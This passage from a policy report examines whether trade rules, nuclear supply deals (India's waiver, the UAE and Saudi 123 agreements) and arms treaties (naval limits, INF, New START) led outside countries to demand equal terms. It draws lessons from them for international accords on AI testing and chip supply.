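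Article VII has more specific rules on recognition. Japan may recognise British results without recognising Brazilian ones, but it must give Brazil an adequate opportunity to negotiate entry to the agreement or a comparable one of its own. It must also tell the WTO about the negotiations early enough for other members to express an interest, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. If Japan accepts foreign tests without an agreement, it must give Brazil a chance to show that its tests deserve the same treatment.

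So Brazil has a right to negotiate but is not guaranteed an agreement. Article VII is closer to conditional MFN than to unconditional MFN, because Brazil has to ask to join and bring tests of an acceptable standard to get equal terms. This requirement keeps free riding low. It also gives Japan and Britain a reason to write down what counts as an acceptable test before the first country applies, because they will find it hard to defend a refusal without a published standard.

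Article VII may not apply, because it concerns the authorisation, licensing or certification of service *suppliers*. It fits a system in which Japan licenses developers based partly on test results. If Japan instead approves each model separately, Brazil could argue that only Article II applies, which would suit Brazil better. WTO members have not settled this question for AI.

Many accords would fall outside these rules. GATS covers government measures that affect trade in services, so it does not apply to a private agreement between two developers to slow their training, or to a channel for governments to exchange warnings. Members could also list exemptions from Article II when the agreement took effect, and Article V allows broad regional agreements to offer better terms to their own members. Chips are goods, so GATT applies to them instead. Its MFN rule covers exports as well as imports,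 so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would conflict with it by refusing chips to countries that stay out.

The founders of such a treaty would rely on the security exception, which both agreements contain in similar words. It lets a member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect those interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. The right to withhold information would probably protect the exchange of confidential reports about dangerous models. Commercial recognition of tests would be harder to defend as a response to an emergency.

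The United States has long argued that each government alone decides when the exception applies, but WTO panels have rejected that view. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022, other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed those rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because Washington blocked new appointments. As a result, the rulings never took effect.

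An outsider's chances therefore depend on which country it challenges. Brazil, Japan and Britain have joined a substitute appeals arrangement, so a Brazilian victory over Japan could become binding. The United States has not joined, and could block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases.

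## Whether nuclear supply agreements led others to demand the same terms

When a government lets its companies sell nuclear reactors or fuel abroad, it usually attaches conditions to stop the buyer from making a bomb. The two governments negotiate these conditions while other possible buyers watch what each side gets. A government that supplied AI chips only to countries that guarded them and admitted inspectors would be making much the same bargain. Nuclear supply agreements are a weaker guide to a pause between two rival developers, because neither is buying from the other.

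Nuclear supply agreements also rest on a general rule that has no equivalent in AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The treaty does not forbid these countries to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which splits most readily, and reprocessing extracts plutonium. Either process can produce material for reactor fuel or a bomb, so suppliers have tried to limit both through the terms of individual deals.

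### Japan and the European inspection terms

The earliest case concerned inspections rather than sales. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, had inspected civil plants in its member states since about 1960. Members such as West Germany did not want the IAEA to repeat all that work when they joined the NPT. In April 1973, Euratom and its seven members without nuclear weapons signed an agreement with the IAEA under which Euratom would keep inspecting and the IAEA would verify its findings, partly by observing its inspectors at work.

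When Japan signed the NPT in February 1970, its government declared that its safeguards agreement must not leave it worse off than other parties, including those that negotiated as a group. Inspections cost money, interrupt work and can expose trade secrets, so stricter terms could have put Japanese companies at a disadvantage against their West German competitors. Japan then delayed ratifying the treaty while it negotiated.

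The IAEA met the demand on the condition that Japan's national inspectorate was as independent and technically effective as Euratom's. By early 1975, negotiators had a text under which the agency would use the Japanese inspectorate much as it used Euratom's and treat Japan no less favourably. These terms were close to conditional MFN. Japan ratified the NPT in June 1976 and signed the safeguards agreement the following March.

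The demand probably delayed Japan's membership, but so did conservative politicians in Tokyo, some of whom did not want to give up the option of building nuclear weapons for good, while others doubted that the United States would protect Japan. The harm from the concession is harder to assess. In Europe, a Belgian or Italian official could inspect a German plant, whereas Japanese officials inspect Japanese companies, so the IAEA was giving similar credit to an inspectorate that was arguably less independent. But Japan had to improve its inspectorate to qualify, and one of the countries most able to build a bomb joined the treaty.

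Optimists about narrow accords would expect this result. It depended on the IAEA's ability to define "equivalent" and refuse the better terms to anyone who fell short. A published standard for AI safety tests could serve the same purpose, although methods for measuring a laboratory's competence at testing AI are much less settled than methods for accounting for uranium.

### India's exception and Pakistan's claim

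India never signed the NPT, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. After the first test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which agrees on non-binding export guidelines by consensus. From 1992, those guidelines ruled out most sales to any country that kept some of its nuclear activities outside safeguards, except the five nuclear powers the NPT recognises.

In July 2005, the United States and India announced plans to trade anyway. India agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. Congress changed American law in 2006 to allow the deal. In September 2008, after objections from several smaller members, the NSG exempted India from the guideline.

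Pakistan, which like India had nuclear weapons and had stayed outside the NPT, asked for the same treatment. President George W. Bush answered in Islamabad in March 2006 that India and Pakistan were "different countries with different needs and different histories". Pakistan's history included the network of the scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan, which had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan had no MFN clause, so the United States could reject the comparison without further obligation, and Pakistan never got a waiver.

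Pakistan did get reactors from China. China had built one at Chashma in the 1990s, and when it joined the NSG in 2004, it said it would finish a second under an earlier contract. In 2010, China confirmed that it would supply two more at Chashma, and it later sold Pakistan two much larger ones near Karachi. All four were running by 2022, under IAEA safeguards.

The Indian waiver probably did not cause these sales. China had been Pakistan's supplier long before 2005, and it formally justified the new reactors at Chashma by saying that its older agreements with Pakistan covered them. But the waiver made American objections less convincing, because the United States had just persuaded the same group to exempt its own partner from the same rule. So the precedent probably made the sales politically easier for China, which already wanted to make them.

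India and Pakistan's later bids to join the NSG also became linked. Both countries applied in May 2016, about a week apart. China insisted on common rules for applicants outside the NPT, and since the group works by consensus, neither has joined, though India has kept its waiver.

Sceptics about precedent can explain most of this. India was a large market that Washington wanted as a partner against China, and it got an exception. Pakistan cited that exception but failed to get one of its own, then got reactors from China, a powerful ally. For AI, the case suggests that a government denied the chip terms its neighbour got will look for another seller. Its success depends on who else makes good chips, and that seller may use the precedent as an excuse.

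The exception also delivered less than promised. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours strict export conditions, says the Bush administration expected reactor sales to follow. No American company has sold India a reactor since the deal took effect in 2008.

### The promise to the United Arab Emirates

American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have a "123 agreement" with the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act lists nine conditions for these agreements. A buyer must get American consent before enriching or reprocessing material obtained under the agreement, but the law does not require it to renounce those activities altogether.

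In 2009, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed not to enrich or reprocess nuclear material anywhere on its territory, under Article 7 of its agreement with the United States (U.S. Government, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). President Barack Obama noted in his message to Congress, printed in the same document, that no partner had accepted such an obligation in an agreement of this type before. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. This supplement to a country's standard safeguards gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to more places, including undeclared sites, so that they can look for secret nuclear work.

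In return, the United States confirmed that the terms it gave the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it might give any other country in the Middle East without nuclear weapons, according to Obama's message. The promise covers only terms granted "in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement". The negotiators took the idea from a 1981 agreement with Egypt.

The UAE's equal-terms clause is weaker than an unconditional most-favored-nation clause. The Arms Control Association says it lets the UAE revisit the deal if another state in the region gets better terms. Under Article 14, either government can ask for a review of the agreement at any time, but they can amend it only if both agree. Even if another state got better terms, the UAE's ban on enrichment would stay in force until Washington agreed to lift it. If the UAE began enriching without US consent, the United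 States could demand its material and equipment back and end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

On the day the two sides signed, the Emirati government was already calling its policy a "gold standard" (UAE Embassy, *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement*, 2009). Strictly, the term means giving up enrichment and reprocessing, though members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol as well. Obama said in his message that the agreement could serve as a model for other countries in the region.

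Hardly any other country has copied the gold standard. Jane Darby Menton of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, reports in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (2026) that only two of the 26 agreements in force meet it, those with the UAE and Taiwan. Nephew, a former American official, writes in *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (2026) that Vietnam would not accept the restrictions, and that the Obama administration began to judge each partner separately. That made the policy more flexible, but it also made refusals look personal. Saudi Arabia, a long-standing American partner, could ask why it should accept limits that others had escaped.

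This is evidence against the optimists. Strict limits spread poorly because the first country's acceptance of one gave the next country no reason to want the same. Most countries that already had agreements kept looser terms, which were a more attractive precedent to cite.

Some defenders of looser terms say that the gold standard drove buyers to Russia. J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* cites Turkey and Egypt as warnings, saying that both turned to Russia when they had no 123 agreement. But Turkey had signed one, as Andrew Leber notes in a discussion of the Saudi deal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), so something else must explain its choice. Nephew thinks that generous financing explains at least part of Russia's and China's success with buyers, and that American conditions may have been a complication.

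The UAE had an early chance to use the promise as political leverage. According to an opinion article on Energy Central, it threatened to renegotiate when Obama accepted continued enrichment in Iran in the 2015 nuclear deal. Its legal case would have been weak because the Iran deal was not an American nuclear cooperation agreement. The UAE did not start enriching, and its agreement survived.

### What Saudi Arabia obtained

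Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated a 123 agreement for more than a decade, and the talks repeatedly stalled because Riyadh would not give up enrichment or adopt the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two countries' energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

| | UAE (2009) | Saudi Arabia (2026) |
|---|---|---|
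| Uranium enrichment | Forbidden | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing |
| Additional Protocol | Required before any American exports | Not required |
| Inspections beyond standard safeguards | Throughout the country | Only at sites of US-Saudi cooperation |
| Suppliers | The UAE may cooperate with other countries | Saudi Arabia agrees to use "qualified suppliers", a category that favours American companies |

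In place of the Additional Protocol, the two governments wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. Inspectors could visit a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. But the Arms Control Association reads the agreement as giving them no right to insist on seeing an undeclared site elsewhere in the country. The arrangement would therefore help inspectors detect material missing from a joint plant, but would be much less useful for finding a secret one.

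If the United States did supply an enrichment plant, the agreement would limit it to 5 percent uranium-235, or up to 20 percent after a further study. Uranium at 20 percent is already most of the way to weapons grade, which is 90 percent. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 percent, another 105 to reach 20 percent, and only 27 more to reach 90 percent.

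None of this gives Saudi Arabia enrichment now. Menton points out that the agreement does not oblige the United States to supply the technology, and finds it hard to imagine the study concluding that a Saudi plant makes sense. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to the kingdom in the near term, because it does not yet have a reactor. Trump has said there will be none at all. But there are two classified side letters, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years if the study concluded against a Saudi plant.

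Congress could still stop the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement, but in early December 2026 that looked unlikely. The agreement can take effect after 14 December unless both houses vote against it, and Trump could veto their resolution. On 15 October, Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution to block it, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Merkley's office. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that aides in both parties expected a close result in the Senate. The vote was still pending on 4 December, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

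Congress may still act against the agreement after the review period ends. *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, in The Straits Times, reports that Merkley and Markey promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions after Democrats take control of Congress in January. Congress once required certification that China was meeting certain conditions before export licences could be issued, and it could pass a similar law for Saudi Arabia.

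The day after he announced the agreement, Trump said that it also depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. The agreement's text does not mention the Accords. The Saudis had not expected Trump's statement, according to AP's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026), and they insist on a path to Palestinian statehood first. In *Saudi-US nuclear deal sparks fear of arms race across the Middle East*, Salem, Shalev and Gharagozlou (2026) cite two Israeli sources who said Israel hoped to influence the process through the White House or Congress. If the deal fails over this condition, pressure from Israel, which is not a party to it, may be part of the reason. But Israel wants Saudi Arabia to recognize it and not to enrich uranium, rather than equal terms for itself.

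### Who has cited the Saudi terms

By early December, the UAE had apparently not invoked its clause. A July article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, *טראמפ בצרות* (2026), is weak evidence to the contrary. It reported that the UAE was demanding to reopen its agreement but left open whether the UAE would use its right to do so.

The UAE has a reasonable claim, because it had to accept the Additional Protocol and a permanent ban on enrichment, and Saudi Arabia has avoided both. Washington could reply that the UAE's terms are not worse overall, since Saudi Arabia has agreed to a restricted list of suppliers while the UAE was free to have a South Korean company build its reactors. It could also say that the Saudis have obtained a study and a procedure, not permission to enrich. Both governments could cite the words "scope and effect" to support their positions.

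The UAE's silence so far is therefore only weak evidence that the clause does not matter. The Saudi agreement was not yet in force, and Trump's condition might still have blocked it, so the UAE had good reason to wait. It may also want something other than enrichment. Menton notes that most countries have found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium than to make it. The UAE could keep its enrichment ban and use its claim to ask for better fuel guarantees or some other favour.

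The promise to the UAE did not prevent the Saudi deal. The Saudi talks took a long time, but published accounts attribute this to Saudi resistance to the conditions and American concern about weapons. They do not attribute it to the Emirati clause, although pessimists would expect Washington to hesitate before giving Riyadh something that Abu Dhabi could claim too. Because the clause leads only to negotiations, it seems to have placed little burden on the United States, and it gives the UAE correspondingly little protection.

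South Korea is a less clear case. Its 123 agreement already allows it to enrich uranium to below 20 percent if a joint high-level commission agrees. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* argues that Washington could hardly refuse South Korea, a treaty ally, after saying yes to Saudi Arabia. But the timing suggests that the July agreement did not cause the change in American policy, because Trump dropped opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, eight months before the Saudi signing. The two governments have since been negotiating the scope of a programme that would not use American technology.

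In the same month, Washington and Riyadh announced that they had finished negotiating, so news of the Saudi terms could have helped South Korea. But no South Korean official appears to have used the argument in public. More likely, the same administration made both concessions because it wanted nuclear business and was less worried about enrichment than its predecessors, not because one deal led to the other.

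Iran has openly cited the Saudi deal. Salem and colleagues report that Ali Zeinivand, a spokesman for Iran's interior ministry, told reporters in July that "America has a history of discrimination" in deciding which countries may have nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran in February, partly over its enrichment. Iran loses nothing by making the complaint, and it would probably have resisted American demands anyway. But the Arms Control Association expects the Saudi terms to make it harder for the United States to press Iran to accept the Additional Protocol and to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iran has long objected to limits that other countries without nuclear weapons do not face.

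Saudi Arabia itself demanded equal terms throughout. J Street reports that the Saudis argued the gold standard treats NPT members unequally. The agreement that critics now call a precedent is therefore partly a response to earlier agreements.

### Whether exceptions spread

Critics of the Saudi deal expect other buyers to demand the same terms and other suppliers to offer them. Nephew asks whether Washington would be comfortable if China built an enrichment plant in Cuba under Chinese inspections, or if Russia did the same in Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* describes a slippery slope that begins with the next country to buy American technology. One contributor to the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* writes that Washington has successfully restricted fuel-making technology for both friends and enemies. Refusing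 everyone is easier to defend than making exceptions, because an ally can see that the refusal is not an insult.

Defenders reply that without an American deal, Saudi Arabia would buy from China or Russia under weaker conditions. This is plausible for reactors, since Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two. There is much less evidence that China or Russia would supply enrichment technology. Neither has supplied it to the kingdom so far, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear matters. Russia also has a commercial reason to refuse, since it prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor and would lose that income if the customer made its own.

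So the United States may have conceded more than it needed to on enrichment, even if a rival would have sold the reactors. But Saudi Arabia might have rejected any agreement without an enrichment path and bought Russian or Chinese reactors. In that case, the concession gave the United States influence over the programme. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the Saudis were bluffing.

Another defence is that American involvement brings oversight. In *What The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for the American Nuclear Industry*, written in November 2025 before the text was public, Toohill said that Saudi Arabia was opening its entire nuclear sector to American standards and international scrutiny. Under the text, however, the extra inspections apply only where the two countries cooperate. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi has nevertheless called the inspection provisions satisfactory. His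 view deserves some weight, though his agency depends on the cooperation of both governments.

The claim that the deal is a one-off is harder to assess. Menton thinks some of its terms would be difficult or undesirable to copy. For instance, Washington might not accept bilateral safeguards in a country that also planned to buy from other suppliers, because the extra inspections would not cover the plants those suppliers built. This gives American negotiators a defensible reason to refuse the next applicant the same terms. But a government willing to buy only from American suppliers could still qualify, and many governments might promise to do so.

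The India case provides some evidence that one exemption does not necessarily lead to others. Since 2008, the NSG has not given any other country a waiver like India's, although Pakistan has long sought one. If critics in 2008 expected many countries to win the same exemption, that has not happened, but they were right that the rule had lost some of its authority, since China's later sales met little more than protest.

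Few countries were in a position to ask for India's terms, because few are outside the NPT. Many more could ask for the Saudi terms, because Saudi Arabia is an ordinary NPT member without nuclear weapons. India's record is therefore only modest reassurance that the Saudi agreement will not lead others to demand the same terms.

It is also hard to blame outsiders for the looser terms because the gold standard depended heavily on the continued support of American politicians, and some of them changed their minds. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. As secretary of state, he recommended an agreement without those requirements. Davenport (2026) reported in *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* that Senator Jim Risch, chairman of the Foreign Relations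 Committee, said in November 2025 that any Saudi agreement must meet the gold standard. A year later, he was urging colleagues to support one that did not.

### Looser terms in a surviving regime

These agreements loosened particular conditions but did not cause the wider non-proliferation system to collapse. The number of countries with an Additional Protocol rose from about 90 in 2008 to 144 by 2026. No country has left the NPT over India's waiver or the Saudi agreement. The Emirati and Indian agreements remain in force, and none of the four accords has collapsed because a country outside it demanded the same terms.

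The terms have still loosened. Menton writes that the United States has required the Additional Protocol of its nuclear partners since George W. Bush's presidency, and that only two partners, Argentina and Brazil, have not adopted it. Those two have a joint inspectorate that checks both countries' plants. The NSG accommodated them in its 2011 guideline on enrichment technology by accepting a regional arrangement of that kind in place of the Protocol. Saudi Arabia has neither the Protocol nor such an arrangement, so an American enrichment plant there could go beyond the exception already in the suppliers' rules.

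The exception for Argentina and Brazil is probably the better model. It is based on a practice that another pair of neighbours could adopt to earn the same treatment. India's waiver named only India, so Pakistan could not qualify for it and had good reason to complain of favouritism. Declaring that the waiver set no precedent would not have removed that complaint.

An AI supply accord would have less protection against exceptions than any of these nuclear agreements. When Washington relaxed its conditions for Saudi Arabia, the NPT and the kingdom's standard safeguards agreement still applied. If the United States supplied one country with advanced chips subject to location checks and audits, then supplied its neighbour with the same chips without them, no general AI treaty would set minimum conditions. The first country would have a strong political case for dropping its checks, and Washington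 would have to rely on whatever the first contract said about later deals.

It is too early to say whether the Saudi agreement will have that effect on nuclear supply. If the United Arab Emirates asked for its ban on enrichment to be lifted and succeeded, that would show that the equal-terms clause had weakened an earlier accord. If China or Russia sold enrichment technology to a country without the Additional Protocol and cited the American example, that would be evidence of the wider erosion that critics fear. Neither had happened by early December 2026.

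## Why outsiders strained arms limits but copied hotlines

An arms limit restricts both parties, whereas a nuclear supply agreement places most of its restrictions on the buyer. Countries that have not signed an arms limit can keep building weapons, and outsiders helped weaken several of these limits. Rival governments have also made many agreements that do not limit weapons, including ones that set up crisis hotlines, require warnings about accidents, or set rules for encounters between warships. Outsiders mostly responded to these by making similar agreements of their own.

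### What a third country does to each kind of agreement

Suppose countries A and B agree to limit their missiles, and C does not sign. A gains 10 because B builds fewer missiles. But A loses 1 for every missile C has, because the limit stops A from building more to match them. A also gains 3 from a phone line with B, because it makes a false alarm less likely to start a war.

| C's missiles | A's gain from the limit | A's gain from the phone line |
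|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | −2 | 3 |

Once C has more than 10 missiles, A does better without the limit. C doesn't have to demand anything or even mention the agreement for this to happen.

C also has more reason to copy the hotline than to join the limit. Joining the limit would stop C from catching up, so it will probably refuse unless A and B reduce their weapons to its level. C can easily set up its own line to B, and doing so takes nothing away from A. C's weapons can even make the line between A and B more useful. If C launched a missile and B's radar crews thought it was A's, A and B would urgently need to talk.

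The example assumes that A worries about C's missiles as much as B's and has no other way to counter them. Neither is always true, which helps explain why some limits have lasted for decades with large countries outside them.

### Naval limits between the wars

In February 1922, five countries agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total and accepted 60. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō thought mutual reductions could favour Japan, because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too. Britain and the United States also promised not to extend their fortifications in places such as Hong Kong and the Philippines. Both countries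 had to divide their ships between two oceans, so Japan was stronger in its own waters than the ratio implies (RGS History school information sheet, 2015).

The treaty set a precedent that caused trouble eight years later, when Italy, not Japan, used it. Italy had won the same tonnage as France, and when the five powers met in London in 1930 to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, it claimed equality again. France refused, arguing that it had more coasts and colonies to defend, and neither country accepted the new tonnage limits. Britain worried about what they might build, so the other three powers agreed that any of them could exceed its limits if construction by a country outside those limits threatened its security. The other two could then build more in proportion.

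Japan did better in 1930, winning a limit of about 70 percent of the American tonnage across the newly limited types. In 1934, it demanded full equality and gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty at the end of 1936. Britain and the United States refused to grant equality, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out of a new conference in London. A press report of the time, Papers Past's *JAPAN WITHDRAWS*, quoted a spokesman calling the Washington ratio "unfair to Japan". The U.S. Naval Institute records that American and British leaders were sure they could win an arms race against Japan, so they had little reason to give way.

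Japan was a dissatisfied party, not an outsider, but the ship ratio it demanded rose from 70 percent to 100 percent, much as pessimists about concessions would predict. Much else had changed in Japan, however, including its seizure of Manchuria in 1931. According to an EBSCO history, the military gained power after a failed revolt in 1932, and Japan announced its departure from the League of Nations the following year. *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from the Japanese archive JACAR, links the breakdown of cooperation with the Western powers to Manchuria, not to ship ratios.

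Equality also probably would not have satisfied the Japanese navy. The spokesman said in 1936 that Japan did not want to build up to the British and American level. But according to the encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties*, Japan had begun planning the huge Yamato-class battleships, which it could not build under limits on the size of each ship.

The next two years provide better evidence that an outsider can loosen a limit. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan in March 1936. It dropped the limits on total tonnage and restricted only the size of ships and guns, capping battleships at 35,000 tons. Early in 1938, Japan refused to tell the three governments whether it was building anything larger. They invoked an escape clause and in June raised the cap to 45,000 tons. The timing and size of the increase fit the suspected threat, and the three governments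 gave Japan's refusal as their reason, although Japan had not asked them to change anything.

The peace treaty of 1919 allowed Germany only a small navy and no submarines. On 18 June 1935, Britain made a two-party deal with Germany that allowed it a fleet 35 percent as large as that of the British Commonwealth. The limit for submarines was 45 percent, or up to 100 percent in some circumstances. British officials reasoned that Germany would build a fleet anyway and that a limited one was safer. Britain negotiated without France or Italy, although the three governments had jointly condemned German rearmament two months before.

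- **France** protested that Britain could not release Germany from a treaty that France had also signed. French officials later pointed to the deal when Britain complained about the *Richelieu*, a new battleship that took France beyond its Washington allowance, although Italy's new battleships were the main reason for building it.
- **Italy** objected less strongly. Some historians think the deal helped to convince Mussolini that Britain would put its own interests first.
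- **The Soviet Union** feared a German fleet in the Baltic and planned a much larger navy. In July 1937, it signed its own agreement with Britain on ship sizes, but it kept its Far Eastern fleet partly exempt because Japan had accepted no limits.

These reactions damaged other naval limits more than they damaged the Anglo-German deal. Hitler ended the deal himself in April 1939, after Britain promised to defend Poland. Poland had made no demand about ships, and Hitler's preparations for war are enough to explain his decision.

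### The INF Treaty and China's missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty had no end date, and inspectors from each country could visit certain sites in the other.

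Twenty years later, other countries, most of them much closer to Russia than to the United States, had many such missiles. According to a law-journal note by Crook, President Vladimir Putin and other senior officials suggested that the treaty no longer suited Russia's security needs, and some threatened to withdraw from it.

In October 2007, the two governments complained in the *Joint U.S.-Russian Statement* (2007), published by the U.S. State Department, that the treaty was "limiting the actions only of a few states" and called on all interested countries to discuss a worldwide ban. The United Nations' *Number of Missiles Relevant to Treaty Grows ‘Quantitatively and Qualitatively’ Each Day* (2007) records the American delegate, Christina Rocca, saying that the world had paid little attention to other countries' missiles during the Cold War.

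No country with a significant force of these missiles gave them up. The following April, the United States and Russia promised only to analyse the threats together and discuss options, according to the White House (2008). The appeal had offered outsiders nothing in return for joining. They would also have given up more than the founders had, because the treaty allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. The United States and Russia had plenty of those, whereas China, Iran and Pakistan depended much more on missiles launched from land.

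Russia was probably already developing a banned missile when it made the appeal. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that secret work on the 9M729 cruise missile had probably begun by the mid-2000s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia later acknowledged the missile but denied that it could fly 500 kilometres. If the American account is right, other countries' missiles may have been one of Russia's reasons for breaking the treaty, but no public document shows that they were.

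On 20 October 2018, President Donald Trump said the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. According to a Congressional Research Service paper (2019), he cited Russia's violation of the treaty and the disadvantage of being bound by it when China was not. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

Washington's formal case was about Russia's compliance. In December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Moscow 60 days to return to compliance. Russia offered to display the missile, but the United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. NATO governments said that Russian compliance could still save the treaty.

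But the Obama administration had stayed in the treaty after raising the violation with Moscow in 2013, and Defense Secretary James Mattis said in 2017 that the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage. Meanwhile, China's forces were growing. Admiral Harry Harris, the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The day after the treaty ended, Defense Secretary Mark Esper said he wanted to place missiles the treaty had banned in Asia.

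The violation was probably necessary for the American withdrawal, since it gave Washington legal grounds and the support of its NATO allies. China's missiles probably made Washington less willing to spend years trying to save the treaty. China had made no demand, so even if its arsenal helped end the treaty, this was not a precedent effect.

### New START and who should be counted

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments could not formally renew it because it permitted only one extension, which they had used in 2021, as the Russian news outlet RBC (2026) explains. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump first responded warmly but did not accept the offer.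 He wanted a "new, improved and modernised" agreement that included China, according to the National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*.

On 26 February, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that any agreement limiting nuclear weapons must involve the United States, China and Russia. *China Rejects US Nuclear Talks Demand as Unfair & Unfeasible* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, reported that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that the demand was "unfair, irrational and impossible" because China's forces were on a completely different level.

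Two days before the treaty expired, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov told reporters that talks on a future system would be impossible without considering British and French nuclear weapons, according to the Russian newspaper Vzglyad (2026). He later said that Russia wanted to negotiate with the United States alone, without China, but could not ignore the British and French arsenals (Gestión's *Rusia acepta retomar las negociaciones sobre el desarme nuclear con Trump*).

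| Country | Estimated warheads | Position on new limits |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,420 | Will talk to the United States, but wants British and French weapons considered |
| United States | 5,042 | Wants China to accept limits |
| China | 620 | Says the two largest powers must cut first |
| France | 290 | Reluctant, because its arsenal is comparatively small |
| Britain | 225 | Reluctant for the same reason |

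UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* reports the first three figures, which are estimates for January 2026 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The French and British figures come from RBC.

The two largest nuclear powers each want to bind outsiders, but not the same ones. If both insisted, two-party talks would become five-party talks, and three of the five countries think their arsenals are too small for them to take part. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that China says it would join only if the American arsenal shrank to a size comparable with its own. On SIPRI's figures, that would mean a cut of about 88 percent.

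China's reasons go beyond numbers. In August 2025, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that its security environment and nuclear policy were also totally different from America's (TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump’s call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*). For instance, China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States does not. Secrecy also protects a small force better than a large one, so inspections would harm China more.

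Trump answered that China would catch up within five years, but SIPRI's figures do not support this for total warheads. RBC reports growth of about 100 warheads a year from 2023, which would give China roughly 1,100 by 2030, less than a quarter of the present American total. But China has also built about 350 missile silos, and it could have as many intercontinental missiles as the United States or Russia by the early 2030s. American planners who want enough deployed weapons to deter both rivals at once therefore have reason to worry long before China's warhead total equals America's.

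A common ceiling might suit China better than a proportional cut. In the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes that China would be unlikely to exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. A voluntary promise to stay below 700 would therefore require little of Beijing for now, though the United States, Russia and China would have no formal way to verify it.

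Outsiders caused only some of New START's trouble. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The first Trump administration tried to bring China into the talks in 2020, but China refused, and the Biden administration extended the treaty anyway. China's arsenal was then a little over half its present size, so by 2026 both the administration and the problem it faced had changed. China's absence probably contributed to the American decision not to keep observing the limits informally, but this effect depended on who was president.

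### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

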